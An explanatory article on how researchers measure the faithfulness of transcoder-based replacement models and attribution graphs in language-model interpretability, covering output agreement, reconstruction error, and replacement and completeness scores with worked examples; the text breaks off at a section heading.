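# Faithfulness metrics for replacement models and attribution graphs

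## What are replacement models and attribution graphs, and what would make them faithful?

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some hard-to-read parts for simpler ones trained to give the same results. An attribution graph is a diagram, drawn from a replacement model, of the steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a trained network by describing the computation inside it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic joined the two in their present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They built replacements for a small 18-layer language model and for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, then drew graphs of how each model completes an acronym or adds two numbers.

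Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, and they are faithful if they also describe the original model. This depends on what the replacement model keeps from the original and what it changes.

### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

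$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. This is why it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed.

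Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at the others and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the contents of the other positions and writes the result to the stream. Computing the weights is nonlinear, but once they are fixed, carrying the contents across is linear. The method for building attribution graphs relies heavily on this linearity.

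The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ maps the neurons back to the stream. Layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a number computed from the stream itself, comes before most of these operations.

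One way to understand an MLP is to interpret its neurons one at a time. By Barez and colleagues' criteria, a neuron represents "blue" if it is strongly active wherever that word occurs, stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Many neurons fail such a test because they respond to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Neurons are also seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really firing. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features researchers extract to get around polysemantic neurons are in effect single neurons, which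 weakens the case against interpreting neurons directly.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It has far more hidden units, called features, than the residual stream has dimensions, but only a few are active on any token. Researchers interpret a feature from the text that activates it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes.

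The older sparse autoencoder also finds sparse features, but it reconstructs an activation from itself, so it describes what a layer contains, not how the layer computes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature before an MLP that responds to Polish surnames and, on some prompt, activates another feature after the MLP. An experiment on that one prompt cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature fires on other prompts without the later one activating, because the link runs through many neurons whose response changes with the input. If a transcoder replaces the MLP, the link between the two features becomes a fixed number multiplied by the earlier feature's activation.

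Write $x^\ell$ for the input of the MLP at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ for its output and $a^\ell$ for the feature activations. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) computes

$$a^\ell = \sigma\!\left(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell + b_{enc}^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell a^\ell + b_{dec}^\ell$$

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$, which determines how strongly it activates, and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, which is the direction it adds to the output. The reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the sum of the decoder directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector. The number of features is usually at least 32 times the size of the input vector (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025, *circuit-tracer*). The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU or JumpReLU. JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise.

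Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the transcoder, on up to billions of tokens of text. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a^\ell \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, which penalises the transcoder for using many features at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

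PLTs have a practical drawback. As Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, point out, similar features tend to emerge at layer after layer, so a single concept fills a graph with near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define it without constant terms:

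$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature at the first of $L$ layers now has $L$ decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to, while a feature at the last layer has one. The reconstruction of any MLP output draws on features from all the layers up to that point, so the whole set has to be trained jointly:

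$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

In the sparsity term, $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert$ is the norm of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors concatenated, and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying the activation by this norm prevents the transcoder from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations and huge decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at one, a strongly active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates the number of active features.

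Some recent transcoders drop the penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a fixed budget of active features for the whole model, 360 in its main experiment on a 36-layer model. It ranks the features of all layers together by activation times decoder length, keeps the top 360 and sets the rest to zero. Training then determines how many features each layer gets, and the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, get more.

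None of these training objectives depends on the inner workings of the MLP. The reconstruction term compares only output vectors, and the sparsity constraint applies only to the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training text might have learned a fundamentally different function, which would fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on a broad range of text and by making the CLT match the MLP output at every layer, not just the model's final answer. Matching every layer makes the CLT pass through roughly the same intermediate states as the original model, but it doesn't determine how the CLT gets from one state to the next.

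### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

Researchers build the replacement model by replacing each MLP in the original network with the transcoder's reconstruction of its output, leaving the attention layers unchanged. They can then run it on any text and compare its predictions with the original's.

The test is hard because the transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives a stream that earlier reconstructions have already distorted. Small errors in the early layers give later transcoders inputs unlike any in their training data, and the errors compound.

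Ameisen and colleagues therefore study a second model, the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They first run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs. They then make three changes to the replacement model.

1. **Freeze attention.** Every head uses the recorded attention pattern as a set of constants instead of computing its own. Heads still carry information between positions, but only by a linear operation.
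2. **Freeze normalisation.** The recorded denominators also become constants, which leaves layer normalisation linear too.
3. **Add the errors back.** At each layer and token position, they compute what the transcoder missed on the original activations, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, and add it to the transcoder's output as a fixed vector.

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly. At the first layer, both models have the same token embeddings and attention pattern, so the transcoder receives the same input as the original MLP. It outputs $\hat{y}$, and adding the stored error $y - \hat{y}$ gives the original MLP's output $y$. The next layer therefore starts from the same residual stream, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

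That argument does not depend on the quality of the transcoder. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce a perfect match, because the error vectors would then contain every MLP's entire output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, an exact match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models compute in the same way.

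The local replacement model can diverge from the original model once activations change. Suppose that, along one direction, an MLP outputs 5 on the prompt and the transcoder outputs 4, so the stored error is 1. If a nudge to the residual stream raises the MLP's output to 7 but the transcoder's to only 4.5, the local replacement model still adds the old error of 1 and outputs 5.5 instead of 7. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and generally becomes less accurate farther away. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that the match doesn't carry over to a different prompt either, because the error terms are specific to one input.

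### Nodes and edges

After the three changes, the only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions of the features. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the input to any feature splits cleanly into a sum of contributions. The attribution graph records this sum. It has four kinds of node:

- *Token nodes* hold the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.
- *Feature nodes* each stand for one active feature at one token position.
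- *Error nodes* each hold the vector $e^\ell$ for one layer and position. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and no interpretation.
- *Output nodes* stand for candidate next tokens. The circuit-tracer library takes the ten likeliest, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ carries the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

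where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the linear weight between the two in the local replacement model. In the simplest case, two PLT features at the same token position with no attention head in between, $w_{s\to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector: it measures how far the direction that one feature writes lines up with the direction that the other looks for. The general formula adds up every linear route. For a CLT,

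$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. For each layer, the matrix $J$ collects all the paths from that layer to the target through the residual stream and attention heads, with each head weighted by its frozen pattern. No path in $J$ goes through another MLP, so an edge is always a direct effect. If one feature acts on another through a third, the graph shows two edges in a row. Edges from token and error nodes follow the same formula, with the embedding or the error vector in place of the scaled decoder vector.

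If a target feature has incoming edges of 1.5 from an earlier feature, 0.8 from a token and −0.3 from an error node, its input is their sum, 2.0. It activates at 2.0 if its JumpReLU threshold is lower than that. Transcoders with bias terms add a constant to the sum. This decomposition is exact for the local replacement model, whereas older methods that traced effects through the MLPs themselves were approximate.

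Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active before the model writes "an". These feed features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn feed features that promote "an". A graph this simple requires heavy pruning, because even short prompts can give graphs with millions of edges. The software keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting both direct and indirect paths.

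Attribution graphs take the frozen attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to a particular word. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why attention went to that word (presumably because "Aunt" came before it). Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when a feature's inactivity explains the answer.

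### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use the one word for at least three properties, and a substitute can have any of them without the others.

Faithfulness often means that the substitute gives the same outputs as the original. Dunefsky and colleagues call the reconstruction term in their training objective the "faithfulness loss", and they measure a transcoder's faithfulness by putting it in place of one MLP and recording how much worse the model predicts the next token. Similarly, in work on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a given task, a circuit is faithful if it preserves the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off. Matching outputs are informative for the replacement model, which has no corrections, but not for the local replacement model, whose corrections guarantee the match.

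A graph can also count as faithful if most of it runs through readable features and little through error nodes. The replacement and completeness scores measure this using the graph's edge weights. This mattered when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that asked, in garbled spelling, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal, even though the local replacement model matched the original as exactly as on any other prompt.

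In the most demanding sense, a replacement model is faithful if it computes by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness and measure it by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing the downstream effects. Matching outputs and interpretable features do not guarantee it, because a transcoder may produce the right vector at every layer through a different computation from the MLP's. A transcoder can also get the steps right for the features it has and still leave much of the computation in error nodes. Mechanistic faithfulness also differs from necessity, which requires that the behaviour break down when a mechanism is removed. The models in *Circuit Tracing* often reach an answer through several mechanisms at once, so a mechanism may be real, and worth finding, even if the others would have been enough without it.

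## How closely does a replacement model reproduce the original's outputs and activations?

Researchers mostly use four numbers to compare a replacement model's predictions and MLP outputs with the original's.

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of token positions at which both models rank the same next token first. Some papers instead report top-1 error, the share of positions at which the models' top-ranked tokens differ.

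*KL divergence* compares the full probability distributions. With $p(t)$ for the original's probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ for the replacement's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

If the original model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$. Both models favour the same token, so top-1 agreement does not reflect the difference. But if the original gives them 0.51 and 0.49 and the replacement gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes even though the KL divergence is below 0.001.

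*FVU*, the fraction of variance unexplained, applies to activations. For MLP outputs $y_n$ with mean $\bar y$ and reconstructions $\hat y_n$,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert y_n - \hat y_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert y_n - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

If the outputs lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and 2 from their reconstructions, the FVU is 0.2, or 20%. A transcoder that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1. Some papers report $R^2$, which is 1 minus the FVU.

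*L0* is the average number of active features per token. If three tokens have 80, 90 and 100 active features, L0 is 90. L0 doesn't measure agreement, but the other three numbers are hard to interpret without it, because a transcoder that is allowed more active features can usually fit better. Papers often report L0 per layer for PLTs and for the whole model for a CLT. PLTs with an L0 of 50 at each of 20 layers use an average of 1,000 features per token across the model.

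### Why errors compound

Researchers normally measure FVU by feeding each transcoder the original model's activations, not the distorted stream that it reads in the replacement model. Write $h$ for the original's MLP input at some layer, $h + \delta$ for the replacement's, and $T$ for the transcoder. The error that this layer adds is

$$T(h+\delta) - \mathrm{MLP}(h) = \big[T(h) - \mathrm{MLP}(h)\big] + \big[T(h+\delta) - T(h)\big]$$

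The left bracket is the reconstruction error that FVU measures. The right bracket is the change in the transcoder's output when its input shifts by $\delta$. Ordinary transcoder training constrains only the left bracket, since the training data contain no $\delta$. A small shift can push a feature over its threshold, making the transcoder write a direction it would not otherwise have written on that token. The combined error is added to $\delta$ and passes to the next layer. The replacement model's attention heads also compute their patterns from the distorted stream, so they may move information from the wrong token.

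Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured this build-up in CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that classifies a picture by matching it to text labels. They trained a CLT on the original model's activations, then used it to replace the MLPs in a growing block of layers that always ended at the last one. They measured classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

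| Layers replaced (numbered 0 to 11) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.65% |
| 10 to 11 | 61.20% |
| 7 to 11 | 62.08% |
| 3 to 11 | 54.84% |
| 0 to 11 | 51.12% |

The average $R^2$ was about 0.91, so the full model's accuracy fell by ten points even though the substitute missed only 9% of the variance at a typical layer. A layer's $R^2$ was a poor predictor of how much replacing it lowered accuracy. The CLT's $R^2$ was lowest around layers 7 to 9, at about 0.86, yet replacing everything from layer 7 onwards was harmless. Layer 0 had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, but extending the replacement from layer 3 back to layer 0 lowered accuracy by almost four more points. Errors in early layers pass through more of the remaining layers before reaching the output.

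PLTs gave much the same result, with 53.89% accuracy when they replaced every layer. Almost all of the accuracy loss came from the image-patch tokens. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs only at the summary token that CLIP uses for its answer, accuracy stayed at 61.74%, even with all 12 layers replaced.

### Anthropic's figures

For language models, the usual reference point is the work of Ameisen and colleagues. The replacement model built from their largest CLT (10 million features) for the 18-layer model chooses the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Agreement rose with the size of the CLT, and CLTs did better than both PLTs and the model's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero.

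The 50% depends on the choice of test tokens. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts and target tokens at random, then kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removes the many easy tokens on which almost any two language models agree. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many there are in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, where they compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version of it trained to reason at length. On text from the reasoning model, the two models chose the same next token 60.8% of the time, with no transcoders involved. An unfiltered score of 60% could therefore be worse than Anthropic's 50%.

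The filter also removes tokens that the original model gets wrong, which may be hard to match. Agreement on ordinary text is probably above 50%, but the filtered figure isn't enough to confirm this. Others who cite the result tend not to mention the filter. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still give about 50% for full replacement and describe it only as a share of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

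The same CLT has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, at an L0 of 88. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT has 30 million features and an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235, so it has nearly twice the error despite using nearly three times as many features per token. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because that gave readable graphs, and as Haiku's CLTs grew, they raised the sparsity penalty to keep L0 from rising. Denser CLTs would probably reconstruct both models better, but their graphs would be harder to read.

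The replacement model misses half of the test tokens despite an error of 11.5%, partly because errors compound. The test also contributes, since a token predicted with 50% confidence may have a close second, and a modest error can put that second token ahead. Ameisen and colleagues call output matching a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere along the computation can ruin the result.

### Why a 0.6B model reaches 98.7%

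Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report far higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters store and recall facts about a user. At 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts, with an average KL divergence of 0.0004. Agreement was 97.3% at both 4 and 8 billion parameters and 98.7% at 14 billion. Three differences from Anthropic's test could explain the higher agreement.

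Mao and colleagues' prompts make the original model's outputs much easier to match. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from memory. They compared the models at a single position in each prompt, right after a fragment of structured output that nearly determines what kind of word comes next. In the deciding task, only four continuations are valid (ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE), so a replacement model could lose much of the computation and still pick the right one. They also don't describe any filter to exclude confident predictions. The sample is also small, with 150 prompts per model, so 98.7% means two mismatches and 97.3% means four.

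Mao and colleagues' transcoders are probably less sparse in total than Anthropic's CLT. They are PLTs with 163,840 features at every layer. The ones for the 0.6B model are a "low-L0" variant, but the active features of PLTs add up across layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an L0 of 19 at one layer of the 1.7B model's transcoders, which come from the same collection. If the other 27 layers are similar, about 530 features are active per token, six times the 88 in Anthropic's CLT.

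The error terms may matter more than either. Mao and colleagues build their graphs with the local replacement model, whose stored errors guarantee that it matches the original. They do not specify whether they also included the errors when they measured agreement, but two details suggest they might have. First, the sparser transcoders did as well as the denser ones or slightly better, which would be odd if the score depended on reconstruction quality. Second, the KL values, all between 0.0004 and 0.0026, are about what rounding alone could produce. The experiments ran in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that represents logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. The KL divergence is roughly half the variance of the logit errors, so random rounding on that scale gives a value near 0.001.

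If the error terms were on, the 98.7% match is not evidence about the transcoders. That would also undercut Mao and colleagues' use of the figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for extracting facts in the 0.6B model. If the error terms were off, the match is evidence about the transcoders, but only at one tightly constrained position per prompt. Either way, the figure doesn't show that replacement models improved from 50% to 99% in a year.

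### Checking the states in between

A replacement model could give the right answer because its later layers happen to correct the errors of its earlier ones. To detect this, researchers have to examine the residual stream at intermediate layers. Hu and colleagues did this most thoroughly, though with an unusual kind of replacement model.

Their adapters model the difference between two models. The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the version trained to reason. At each of the 28 layers, Hu and colleagues keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder $T$ to supply what reasoning training changed:

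$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{target}}(x)$$

Attention comes from the target model. Most of the MLP computation therefore stays in dense, unexplained neurons. The transcoders have much less to reproduce than a CLT that replaces everything, so their scores are not comparable with Anthropic's. The transcoders use an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token.

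Hu and colleagues compare their adapters with two reference points, using 5 million tokens sampled from the target model. When they replaced the target's MLPs with the base model's and added no adapter, the resulting model's top token differed from the target's 28.5% of the time. Fine-tuning those MLPs directly, with no sparsity requirement, reduced the error to 8.5%, which is about the best they could expect. The error was 13.6% with the sparsest adapter and 9.2% with the densest, so the sparsest closed about three quarters of the 20-point gap and the densest closed nearly all of it.

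For the intermediate states, Hu and colleagues compute the error in the residual stream after each layer, $\lVert \hat h_\ell - h_\ell\rVert^2 / \lVert h_\ell\rVert^2$. The denominator is the squared length of the stream instead of its variance, so this ratio is not an FVU. The stream also contains everything that earlier layers added, so the ratio can be small even if one layer's contribution is badly wrong. They acknowledge that the ratio is hard to interpret alone, and they also test how the errors affect the output. They replace only the first $k$ layers, only the last $k$, or a single layer, keep the target's other layers unchanged, and measure the KL divergence of the final output.

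In every case the divergence was lower than with all layers replaced, and it fell steadily as more of the original layers were used. This is evidence that later adapters were not compensating for errors made by earlier ones. If they were, passing the stream back to the original layers halfway through would expose the uncorrected errors and make the output worse.

The adapters do well on this test partly because Hu and colleagues trained them for it. Their objective penalises errors in the final output and the hidden states, and it also includes a "bridging loss". This term runs the replacement's hidden state at a layer through the target's remaining layers and penalises the KL divergence at the output, then does the same with the target's hidden state and the replacement's remaining layers. An adapter trained without this term still had low hidden-state error, but its KL divergence under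 partial replacement was substantially higher. A replacement can therefore be close to the original at every layer, as measured by squared error, and still produce states that the original's layers do not process correctly.

They also had the replacement models generate text on their own, so that each wrong token became part of the input for later tokens. The adapters stayed coherent over thousands of tokens, wrote answers about as long as the target model's (around 13,000 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems), and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

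A replacement model trained on the original's final outputs may do well only under its training conditions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a four-layer language model to compare transcoders with the paper's own method, which splits a model's weights into simple parts. Transcoders trained end to end on the model's final output were less robust than the weight-based method when the evaluation procedure differed from the training procedure. A replacement that computes as the original does should score about the same under both procedures.

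### Neurons that reconstruct worse but predict better

Most transcoder training minimises reconstruction error, on the assumption that a closer match to the MLP's output makes a better replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this assumption in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They distinguish *reconstruction*, how well a substitute approximates each MLP's output, from *replacement*, how well the whole substituted model approximates the original's predictions. They measure reconstruction by FVU, and replacement by KL divergence and top-1 accuracy.

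Shabalin and Piotrowski compare transcoders with a baseline that keeps only the $k$ most active MLP neurons at each layer and token and sets the rest to zero. The baseline treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and the remaining neurons write to the residual stream through the MLP's own output weights. On Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, it had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that neurons do worse than transcoders on both metrics. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that part of the problem on Gemma is an extra normalisation step after the MLP.

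They then added a correction. If $y$ is the output of the surviving neurons, the corrected output is

$$\hat y = W_{\mathrm{recon}}\,y + b$$

where $W_{\mathrm{recon}}$ is a square matrix that starts as the identity. They trained $W_{\mathrm{recon}}$ and $b$ for 10,000 steps on web text, to reduce both the FVU at each layer and the KL divergence from the original model. The neurons stayed as they were. After this, the KL divergence was lower than that of the transcoders, while the FVU was still substantially higher.

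Two further versions extended the correction. One added a linear map of the MLP's input, which lets the substitute capture the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. The other added both this map and an extra trained contribution from each surviving neuron. Both versions lowered the FVU, but neither improved the KL divergence. Across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested, the transcoders' FVU was between that of the neurons with the basic correction and that of the neurons with the added linear map, but their KL divergence was well above that of every version of the corrected neurons.

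Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison with transcoders is not quite even, because the corrections trained partly on KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders train only on reconstruction and sparsity. A short round of training on KL divergence might have helped the transcoders too. The comparison among the neuron versions avoids this problem because all the corrected versions trained on the same objective. Among them, FVU fell while KL divergence did not, so better reconstruction does not always bring the outputs closer to the original model's, even when the training objective is the same.

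Suppose an MLP's output varies along two directions, one with a variance of 9 that no later layer responds to, and one with a variance of 1 that determines the next token. A replacement that reproduces only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but gets the token wrong. A replacement that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 but a KL divergence of zero. This happens because FVU weights each direction by its variance, regardless of its effect on later layers.

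FVU is therefore an unreliable way to choose between two kinds of substitute, since the one with the higher error may be the better replacement. Training on KL divergence alone also has drawbacks. KL averaged over ordinary text can miss a direction that matters only on rare inputs, and transcoders do detect some specific phrases that single neurons miss. Training on the final output also lets later layers compensate for errors in earlier ones. The bridging loss is one way to combine the advantages of both measures, because it evaluates each intermediate state by its effect on the original's remaining layers. Hu and colleagues have shown that it works for the difference between two related models, which is a much easier target than a whole MLP.

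## How are replacement and completeness scores calculated?

Unlike FVU, the replacement and completeness scores weight each error by how much of it reaches the output through the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues introduced both scores, and Zhuo and colleagues later wrote them as formulas. Both scores use a quantity called influence.

### From edge weights to influence

The raw edge weights $A_{s\to t}$ are hard to compare across the graph, since one node may receive inputs in the hundreds and another in the tenths. The first step is therefore to convert them into shares. For each target node $t$, take the absolute value of every incoming edge and divide by their sum:

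$$\hat A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u\to t}|}$$

Each row of the matrix $\hat A$ corresponds to a target node and each column to a source node. Each row sums to one, except the rows for token and error nodes, which are all zeros because those nodes have no inputs.

These shares cover direct effects. To include indirect ones, define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it. If F1 supplies half of F2's input and F2 supplies 0.6 of the output's, the path from F1 through F2 to the output has a strength of 0.3. Squaring $\hat A$ adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, cubing it does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Influence is the sum over all lengths:

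$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

The closed form works because multiplying $I + \hat A + \hat A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - \hat A$ leaves only $I$. Subtracting $I$ from the series then removes the zero-length path from each node to itself. The series always ends because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can loop.

If the graph has several output nodes, the last step is to average a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities. A feature with an influence of 0.5 on a token of probability 0.6, and an influence of 0.1 on a token of probability 0.3, has an overall influence of $(0.30 + 0.03)/0.9 \approx 0.37$. Zhuo and colleagues include only the most likely token as an output node, so they don't need this step.

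### A small graph worked by hand

Take a graph with one prompt token E, two features F1 and F2, an output Y, and error nodes R1, R2 and R3.

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum of absolute values | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | E 3, R1 1 | 4 | E 0.75, R1 0.25 |
| F2 | F1 2, E −1, R2 1 | 4 | F1 0.5, E 0.25, R2 0.25 |
| Y | F2 6, F1 2, R3 2 | 10 | F2 0.6, F1 0.2, R3 0.2 |

The easiest way to find each node's influence on Y is to work backwards from Y, whose own influence counts as 1. A node's influence is the sum of its outgoing shares, each multiplied by the influence of the node that receives it.

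- F2 feeds only Y, so its influence is 0.6.
- F1 feeds Y directly and through F2: $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$.
- E feeds F1 and F2: $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.525$.
- R1 has $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, R2 has $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, and R3 has 0.2, which makes 0.475 for the errors together.

The shares from the token and the errors add up to exactly 1 in every such graph, because every path traced back from the output ends at a node without inputs and the shares at each step sum to 1.

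### The replacement score

The replacement score is the part of that total that starts at the prompt's tokens:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{Y,e}$$

In the worked graph it is 0.525.

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from Y ends at a token rather than an error node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share, and it stops when it reaches a node without inputs. F1's influence of 0.5 is the probability that the walk passes through F1.

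A walk that hits an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, no matter how many features it passes through first, so small errors compound along a chain. If every node in a chain takes 10% of its input from errors, the replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ when the chain has five links and $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ when it has ten.

### The completeness score

The completeness score is computed node by node. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by influence, with the output counted at weight one:

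$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{Y,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{Y,v}}$$

In the worked graph, F1 and F2 each take 0.75 of their input from non-error nodes, and Y takes 0.8. The score is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.6 + 1} = \frac{1.625}{2.1} \approx 0.77$$

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit" than replacement. It does so because it is the share of the random walk's *steps* that avoid error nodes, so a walk that passes through six features before reaching an error node gets credit for six of its seven steps. In the ten-link chain above, completeness is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the chain had a hundred links.

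This also gives an exact relation between the two scores. The walk takes one step from every node with inputs that it visits, so its average length $L$ is the denominator above, 2.1 steps. It can hit an error node at most once, and does so with probability one minus the replacement score. Therefore

$$\text{Completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{L}$$

which for the worked graph is $1 - 0.475/2.1 \approx 0.77$, as before. Since $L$ is at least one, completeness can never be lower than replacement. At a given replacement score, a graph with longer paths also has higher completeness. PLT graphs tend to have longer paths than CLT graphs (an average of 3.7 edges against 2.3 in one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues), so a PLT can nearly match a CLT on completeness while falling well behind on replacement.

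The formulas do not depend on what the feature nodes represent. For example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) use both scores in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* on graphs whose features each describe a whole conversation turn instead of one token. The completeness score is unrelated to circuit completeness, which concerns what happens when researchers remove a circuit from the model.

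### Should nodes without inputs count?

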